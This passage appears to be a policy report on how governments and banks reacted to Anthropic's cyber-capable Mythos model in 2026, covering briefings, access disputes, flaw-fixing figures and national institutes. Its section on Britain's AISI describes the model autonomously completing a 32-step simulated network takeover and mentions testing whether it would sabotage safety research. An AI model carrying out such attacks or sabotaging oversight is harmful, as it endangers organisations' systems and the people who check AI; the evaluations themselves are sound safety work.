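An Anthropic official told Axios that by launch day the company had briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors". The official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

Senior politicians also knew something before the announcement. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chiefs by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on the call, along with the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies. TheWrap describes a call that Vance held in April after a White House briefing on Mythos, but it lists slightly different participants, so there may have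 been two calls.

The date of the first briefing is not public. If the call The Star reported was about Mythos, the government knew by around 31 March, and any response time counted from 7 April is at least a week too short.

### The meeting at the Treasury

On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Five attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole financial system, and that the meeting was not part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

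Officials could gather the bankers so quickly partly by luck. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that most were already in Washington when officials invited them. They had come for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the biggest banks, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. The coincidence probably saved little time, because Bessent could have phoned them instead, as he and Vance had done with the technology chiefs.

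Accounts of the warning differ. Officials told the bankers to take Mythos seriously and run it on their own systems to find weaknesses, but named no specific threat to banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Mythos AI Model Strikes Fear in Trump Administration, U.S. Banks* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said deploying the model could put customers' data at risk. Bessent may have said both, but a bank's head of security would want to know whether he had recommended the tool or warned against it.

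The public learned of the meeting from Bloomberg two days later. Hassett then confirmed it on television, and a Treasury spokesperson told The New York Times that Bessent had called it to begin "planning and coordination". Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account of what the bankers had heard.

### What the banks did next

Within days, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos. By mid-May, the banks with access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses and sharing what they learned with smaller banks without access, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). The repairs were so urgent that they risked disrupting service to customers.

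Around 20 May, six weeks after the meeting, news emerged that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that bank staff could concentrate on fixing flaws. The pause was a sensible improvisation, since the people who answer examiners' questions are often the ones who would be making the fixes. The OCC was also trying out Mythos itself, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*.

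It is hard to tell how much the Treasury meeting contributed. Dimon said in May that JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on the problem full time, but JPMorgan had the model from the start and Dimon missed the meeting. A bank with access would probably have done much of this work without Bessent's warning. The meeting may have mattered more for the four banks that started testing soon afterwards, either by persuading their chiefs to ask for the model or by making Anthropic more willing to provide it.

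There is little direct evidence that Mythos has prevented harm. Anthropic reported that it helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That case involved fraud rather than the kind of attack on banking software that officials feared.

Two months after the meeting, Congress was still relying on the press. On 8 June the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter to the six bank chiefs in which Representative Maxine Waters cited news reports of the meeting and complained that the banks had not briefed the committee. She asked what the banks were telling regulators about the flaws Mythos had found and how other financial institutions could learn of them. She requested a briefing by 3 July.

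### The argument for a written record

A bank that receives an undocumented warning may still have to prove in court what it was told. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, makes this argument in Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. If one of the five banks suffered a serious cyberattack, Shah expects three kinds of legal claim:

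- **Directors' oversight.** Delaware law requires a company's directors to make a good-faith effort to learn of its most serious risks and to act on clear warnings. Shareholders could argue that the directors ignored one from the country's two most senior financial officials. No court has decided whether such a meeting counts.
- **Disclosure to investors.** Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to disclose material cyber risks. Investors could claim that a bank's filings left out what its chief executive had heard at the Treasury.
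- **Reasonable security.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose security is unreasonable given what it knows. After the meeting, the banks knew more.

The third claim looks weakest for these companies, because the FTC Act exempts banks from the commission's enforcement, although banking regulators can enforce the same prohibition. The first is also hard to win, since shareholders would have to show that directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult if hundreds of employees were fixing flaws. That claim would be stronger against a bank that heard the warning and did nothing.

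Shah's claim about the confusion is better supported. Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell advised clients to install software fixes faster, check their suppliers and limit access to their systems. The firm cited CNBC, NBC and the Financial Times for what Bessent and Powell had told the bankers. It also said that none of its recommended precautions was new.

Shah proposes that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the other main banking regulators issue joint guidance with CISA on how to hold these meetings. They could do it through a supervisory letter, without the long public consultation that a formal rule requires. The guidance would have four parts:

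1. Agencies would say in advance what justifies a meeting: a credible technical assessment that a model is far better at finding or exploiting flaws than earlier tools, evidence that someone has used this skill on software that supervised institutions run, and a judgement that the usual channels are inadequate.
2. The chief executives would have to attend in person. The list would cover systemically important banks, other financial institutions that regulators consider systemically important, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
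3. The agencies would send those who attended a written summary by a set deadline.
4. Each organisation would pass the summary to the board committee responsible for risk, document its response and include the findings in its regular cyber risk assessments.

Regulators have turned informal practices into rules before. In 2021, American banking agencies adopted a common rule for reporting cyber incidents after years of informal coordination. Shah also cites the emergency pipeline security orders issued after the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. The orders lacked enough procedural detail, and officials spent two years revising them.

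Officials have good reasons to avoid writing things down. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand the record, other institutions may treat it as a precedent, and officials may find it harder to change their approach later. Shah replies that officials already lost much of this freedom by holding the meeting, because the banks' lawyers are working out for themselves what the warning required, and officials cannot correct interpretations they never see. The proposal would keep the summary confidential under the bank examination privilege, which protects communications between banks and their supervisors.

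Shah does not address a problem with that confidentiality. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank might need permission to use the summary in its own defence. Shareholders could also quote a precise warning against a board that had responded slowly. Even so, the third part of the proposal seems worth adopting by itself. A single page would have made clear whether officials wanted banks to use Mythos, and it could have gone to banks whose chiefs were not at the meeting.

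The second part could slow the next response. The bank chiefs happened to be in town on 7 April, but the heads of power companies and hospital groups were not. Officials would do better to allow a secure call and require a written summary afterwards.

### Which agencies had the model

While Bessent was telling banks to prepare, much of the government had no access to Mythos. The agencies that got it did so separately.

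| Agency | Position | Latest possible start | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Using Mythos | 19 April | At most 12 |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Reportedly testing Mythos | 21 April | At most 14 |
| OCC | Running its own trial | About 20 May | At most about 43 |
| CISA | Full access | About 11 June | About 65 |

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, was the most surprising early user because it belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" two months earlier. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who confirmed the NSA's use, one of whom said other parts of the department were using the model too.

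CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, did not have access to Mythos when Axios published *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* on 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency before the launch. The Treasury was still negotiating for its own access two weeks after its secretary had urged banks to take the model seriously.

Two reports suggest that CISA gained access to Mythos around 11 June, 65 days after the announcement and 51 days after Axios revealed the gap. The delay was longer if counted from CISA's own briefing. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 11 June that the agency did not yet use Mythos but that access was "imminent". Six days later, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency had gained access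 around a week earlier.

By 6 July the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of other agencies, was using Mythos to scan government code and had found many flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Reuters, which first reported the work, could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code the team had checked.

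### A disputed ban and missing guidance

The government's dispute with Anthropic began in contract talks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and agencies had six months to remove them.

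A judge blocked the blacklisting in March and called the government's actions "arbitrary and capricious". But in the week of the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label for the time being. A civilian official who wanted the model in April therefore had to consider a presidential order, a ruling against it and an ongoing lawsuit.

The White House did little to clarify whether federal agencies would get access to Mythos. In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed agencies that officials were working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version" to them. His own office, the Office of Management and Budget, then denied that it was giving anyone access or considering a change of policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).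 The same day, Friday 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss how the government might use Mythos. Both sides called the meeting productive.

In June, agencies' technology chiefs were still waiting for access and guidance. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* quotes one person who described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cyber policy office. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model. Anthropic had partly made up for this by briefing federal technology chiefs itself in early May. A source more sympathetic to the cyber office said it had lobbied for wider access in some cases, and warned that agencies would still have to check each flaw the model found and decide what to do about it. Even after CISA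 received Mythos, the office had not set clear rules for using it.

CISA was also badly weakened. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and Trump's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs and $707 million, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The agency had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early White House calls about Mythos but had little influence, one source said. An industry source said companies no longer knew who at CISA should receive information about threats. CISA later told staff it planned to hire more than 300 people.

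These cuts probably explain less of the 65 days than the White House's control over access. A smaller agency can still run a model, as CISA showed within a month of receiving it, and the restrictions also held back civilian agencies that had not had the same cuts. The supply-chain label cannot be the whole explanation either, because it came from the NSA's own parent department. Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for deciding which agencies should get the model first, so an intelligence agency could arrange its own access while civilian agencies waited for permission.

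Trump's executive order of 2 June gave CISA a role in a new clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. Officials were also discussing whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans across the government. By then many private companies had been using the model for eight weeks.

### How many flaws developers fixed

Access to the model was useful only if someone fixed the flaws it found. Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the launch. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but it gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. The best single figure came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

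The figures are more detailed for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Many maintainers are volunteers already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies repaired their own code faster, and customers using a different Anthropic model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

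The totals had grown by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) counted flaws of every severity found in open-source software:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent well over half of the reports without an outside check, so some of those reports will turn out not to describe real flaws.

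Outside experts questioned some of Anthropic's claims. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though Britain's AISI found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public list, compared with its headline count of 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data.

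Anthropic withheld details of unrepaired flaws to protect users, and its count of fixes may miss those that maintainers make without announcing them. That count rose by only 208 in the roughly two months after Garrity's check. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already had, while Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June.

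## Other governments' responses to Mythos and their requests for access

Most governments outside the United States heard about Mythos when Anthropic announced it. The technology news site The Decoder, drawing on Politico's interviews, reported that in mid-April most European cyber agencies had had little contact with the company, while Britain was already running its own tests. Anthropic had mainly chosen American organisations for Project Glasswing, so other governments had to ask for access or prepare for a tool they could not examine.

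| Government | First major step in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Main body | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test results published, 13 April | 6 | AISI | Letter to businesses on 15 April, banking group's meeting on 22 April |
| European Union | Talks with Anthropic confirmed, 17 April | 10 | European Commission | EU cyber agency testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| India | Meeting with bank chiefs, 23 April | 16 | Finance ministry | Instruction to banks to check and secure their systems |
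| Japan | Meeting with bank chiefs, 24 April | 17 | Financial Services Agency | Working group, and access to an OpenAI model by 29 May |
| Germany | Decision to found an institute, 8 June | 62 | National Security Council | DE-AISI opened on 31 August |

Counting from 7 April makes Britain's response look faster than it probably was. The AI Security Institute also tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview, as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, to see whether the model would sabotage safety research. British officials therefore probably knew about the model before the announcement and took longer than six days to publish.

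### What Britain's testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

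Each of those tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

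Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But even a modest rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Real attackers may not get five attempts, because a failed one can alert the people defending the network. AISI's simulation had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The testers also gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

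The results may also understate what Mythos can do. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that point, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a power station.

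A month later, in May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more informative, because a single success shows that the model can do the task.

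### From the tests to British businesses

On 15 April Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis cited the results in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed before. They also said AISI estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, where they had previously doubled every eight. That is an eightfold increase in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the old rate. The ministers did not explain which measure of capability was doubling, so businesses could not do much with the figure.

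Ministers asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get certified under the government's existing Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. They acknowledged that they would recommend the same precautions against traditional attacks. AISI's tests gave them a reason to press businesses harder, and evidence that did not come from the company selling the model.

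A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent operators of essential services a slightly different message, writing that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses. The test results can support either letter's wording. Mythos completed only six more steps on average than the next best model, but it was the first to take over the whole network. Operators who received both letters might reasonably have been unsure how urgent the problem was.

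On 22 April the Bank of England's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an existing body of banks and financial authorities, met to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group declared the industry prepared for frontier AI. This was a self-assessment by the industry and its supervisors, and the group's June warning that firms might have to fix flaws much faster suggests it was optimistic.

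The group had years of practice, yet it met only one day before India's bankers and two days before Japan's. A standing body seems to have made little difference to how soon people met, though it meant that Britain, unlike Japan, did not have to set up a working group afterwards.

### India's meeting and Japan's negotiations through Washington

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank chiefs and officials from the central bank and the information technology ministry on 23 April. Surabhi (2026) reports in *Mythos threat* that officials told the banks to assess the risks and take precautions to protect customers and their deposits. The central bank was also holding its own consultations. Surabhi mentions no deadline for the banks and no request for access to the model. India has an AI safety institute, but Surabhi doesn't list it among the participants. The instruction was sensible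 but added little to what banks could have learned from news coverage.

Japan convened a similar group the next day. Financial services minister Satsuki Katayama met the heads of the central bank, the stock exchange group and the country's three largest banks. They approved a joint working group on the risks from advanced models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*. Katayama wanted to protect the financial system because a cyberattack on a bank could quickly make people doubt the bank's ability to pay.

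Japan then asked Washington for access. At a meeting of the two countries' finance ministers in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised it, reportedly within two weeks. Katayama said at a press conference on 29 May that two weeks sometimes turned into four. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the wait: American officials were probably still working out how to handle an executive order, and Anthropic's relationship with the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) might affect the model's release, though Katayama did not know how.

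OpenAI had no such dispute. On the same day, after coordinating with the US government, it agreed to give some Japanese financial institutions access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. Katayama said Japan had not had access to frontier AI before, presumably meaning restricted models like this one. The agreement came 52 days after Anthropic's announcement.

The working group had met by then. Katayama called it "a Japanese version of Glasswing" and hoped members would share what they learned from any frontier model. Software suppliers that worked with the banks could carry the lessons to other large clients. Katayama was less confident about reaching power companies or hospitals, because the access contracts were between private companies and the necessary trust did not yet exist in other sectors. These organisations are also the least likely to have hundreds of people to assign to the problem, as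 JPMorgan did.

It is unclear how much of the promised Mythos access Japan received. On 16 June, four days after a US order interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, a journalist asked a question on the assumption that the government and some banks were already using Mythos. The minister, Katayama, replied that Japan had begun testing relatively early compared with other countries but was still setting up a testing environment. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, Katayama contrasts a "Company A" that had suspended its release with a "Company B" that was testing with Japan under limited access. Company B seems to be OpenAI, in which case the testing that continued through the suspension did not involve Mythos.

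Katayama also complained that Washington had not yet given Japan an official explanation of the suspension. Negotiating through the US Treasury had let Japan raise the matter with the people who controlled access, but Japan had still received no advance warning.

Japan also relied on a British evaluation. On 29 May Katayama justified using OpenAI's model partly on the grounds that AISI had found it exceeded a certain threshold. Any government could cite a published British evaluation in this way without having the model, but could not use it to look for flaws in its own software.

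### The European Union's five-month request

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Commission confirms talks with Anthropic | 10 |
| 6 May | Anthropic does not attend a hearing in Parliament | 29 |
| 29 May | Commission officials meet Anthropic in San Francisco | 52 |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | 53–54 |
| 12 June | US order interrupts foreign access | 66 |
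| 1 July | Commission says the offer has not led to access | 85 |
| 2 August | AI Office gains enforcement powers | 117 |
| 10 September | Commission confirms ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | 156 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, said on 17 April that it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the risks. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Commission's AI Office, told the committee that her staff had spoken to Anthropic but had not received the model, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

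By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU its own cyber model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been free to agree. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if the US government decided which models it could see. That month, 30 members from six political groups also wrote to the Commission to ask that ENISA be given access to Mythos.

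Some participants in the hearing did not think the lack of access was an emergency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted governments to keep enforcing existing cyber rules. Both were right that most organisations could improve their security without Mythos. Their argument is weakest for flaws that only Mythos could find, because a European bank without the model had to rely on someone else to report them.

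Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and over the following weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes ENISA as the first EU agency to receive such an offer. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. They had not finished when the US order of 12 June interrupted them.

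Some early Glasswing members, including the security company Dragos, kept their access to the older Mythos Preview after the US export order (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA had not yet received access. The Commission could not reverse the order, but on 14 June it protested that such measures should not discriminate (Euronews, 2026). On 1 July, the day after the United States lifted the restrictions, the Commission confirmed that the offer of access had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, 2026, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*).

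The parliamentary committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, to the hearing on 14 July. Greenberg told members that the company welcomed its talks with the AI Office and ENISA. In *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, White quotes a Dutch member who concluded from the hearing that Anthropic did not care about Europe.

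On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, about 102 days had passed since the offer, and the US order had been in force for only 18 of them. The rest of the delay had several possible causes. After the order ended, Mythos 5 was at first open only to approved American organisations, and Bloomberg reported that the two sides spent months arguing over the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

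Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure platform for testing them, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026. If such a platform had existed in May, it might have removed one of the main subjects of the summer's negotiations.

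### Why the AI Act gave Brussels so little leverage

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Anthropic had not offered Mythos Preview in the EU, so it could argue that the Act did not yet cover the model. But someone who stole the model could use it against a hospital in Lyon even if Anthropic had never had a customer in France.

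In April the Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice that Anthropic had signed. Its spokesman argued that the code obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). On this interpretation, the code applied even if Anthropic did not offer the model in Europe. But the code could oblige Anthropic to examine its own model without requiring it to let others do so.

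Timing further weakened the Commission's position. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. When Mythos appeared in April, the office could request access but not require it.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the office gained in August. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access, including to source code, if the documents are not enough or its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

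By then, the Commission also had a better argument that the Act applied. In June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which Techzine describes as the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, and it came back into wide use after the US order ended. If Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in the EU, the Commission could argue that the underlying model was on the market there. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5 was a separate product with its own safeguards and customers, and the dispute could have lasted months.

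ENISA got access 39 days after the new powers took effect, but nothing the Commission has announced suggests that it used them. Its spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement". The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls the tests one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. That seems too generous, because the Act gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office, whereas ENISA is a cybersecurity agency that received the model by agreement. The prospect of a formal demand may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but it had made its offer two months before the powers took effect.

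The AI Office would also struggle to use its powers often, since it began enforcement with 36 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the EU needed to be able to evaluate AI models' hacking skills in-house, because ENISA had spent weeks asking an American company to let it into Project Glasswing. With staff who could do this, the AI Office could at least test a model soon after gaining the right to see it.

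### Germany founds an institute

The German government did not have access to Mythos at first either. Its cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), was in contact with Anthropic when the National Security Council decided on 8 June to found a national AI safety institute, DE-AISI. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the institute, modelled on Britain's, should quickly test models such as Mythos and advise the government, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

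Mythos probably sped up Germany's existing plan for an AI safety institute. In Seoul in May 2024, Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes, and a group of researchers proposed a design in October 2025. The council's decision came more than two years after the Seoul statement, but the institute opened 84 days later. It started work in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

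DE-AISI opened quickly because it borrowed expertise from two existing agencies, the BSI on security and the Federal Network Agency on model safety. The government calls this a virtual institution and plans to expand it later. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) lists what the government had yet to decide, including the institute's full remit, its legal form, how freely it can spend, and where it will be in the second phase.

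The government has decided that DE-AISI will not be a regulator. Like AISI, it will have to persuade companies to share unreleased models, and its parent agencies could make this harder. One of them, the Federal Network Agency, helps enforce the AI Act in Germany. Developers might fear that the agency would use confidential information from the institute to ask the Commission for an investigation. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with its parent agencies and keep information about individual companies to itself.

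Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, worries that the institute could find a serious danger without another authority being able to act on it. The government has not said which authority would be responsible or when the institute must tell it. A strict ban on sharing results with other authorities would protect companies' trust but could prevent a response to a dangerous finding. The government could avoid this trade-off most of the time by keeping routine results confidential and listing in advance the few findings that the institute must pass on, such as evidence that a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies would then know the terms before they shared anything.

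Pay is another difficulty, because federal rules generally stop bodies that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable government employees. Pralle and colleagues propose making DE-AISI a state-owned limited company, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND exceed those pay limits for compelling reasons and carry 30% of its annual funding into later years. DE-AISI would need a similar law, since state-owned companies do not get these freedoms automatically. Most German proposals would give the institute between €60 million and €75 million a year, close to AISI's budget. In July the government could not yet give details of the institute's legal structure.

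### Why Britain was first

The obvious explanation for Britain's lead is its earlier work with Anthropic. AISI had tested the company's models for years and received pre-release versions of Mythos through an existing collaboration. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted to use only the best outside testers and to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a proven record.

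That explains access better than it explains speed. AISI could publish quickly because its staff had been building cyber tests since 2023, including a simulated network that no model had yet taken over.

An agency did not need a record of testing to get access, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had also received an earlier OpenAI cyber model. ENISA had no more experience with frontier models when it dealt with OpenAI than when it dealt with Anthropic. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to look helpful while its rival was in trouble with Brussels, and unlike Anthropic, it was not in a dispute with the Pentagon.

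American policy probably explains much of the rest. Schaefer reports that the White House took closer control of Mythos after its release and then opposed wider access. Britain was already testing the model by then. Japan and the EU were asking for access that Washington now opposed, and Japan made progress by dealing with Bessent directly. On this account, the British relationship mattered so much because it gave AISI early access.

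Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it beforehand, the Financial Times reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations did get access. AISI had more experience with Anthropic by then than in April, but this was not enough to secure access.

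Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. British officials fear that American companies are becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "unserious" to base a British AI strategy on AISI for more than the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. One withheld model is weak evidence of a policy, but it shows that Britain does not control AISI's access to models.

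The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring this would give AISI the right to test models, which it has never had. But if the law, like the EU's, covered only models offered in its own market, a company could avoid it by leaving British organisations off its list of approved partners.

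## June 2026: the US order that took two models offline

American officials were also debating compulsory checks on new models in the spring of 2026, and reversed themselves several times. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI, the department's testing centre, examine their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often gave the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

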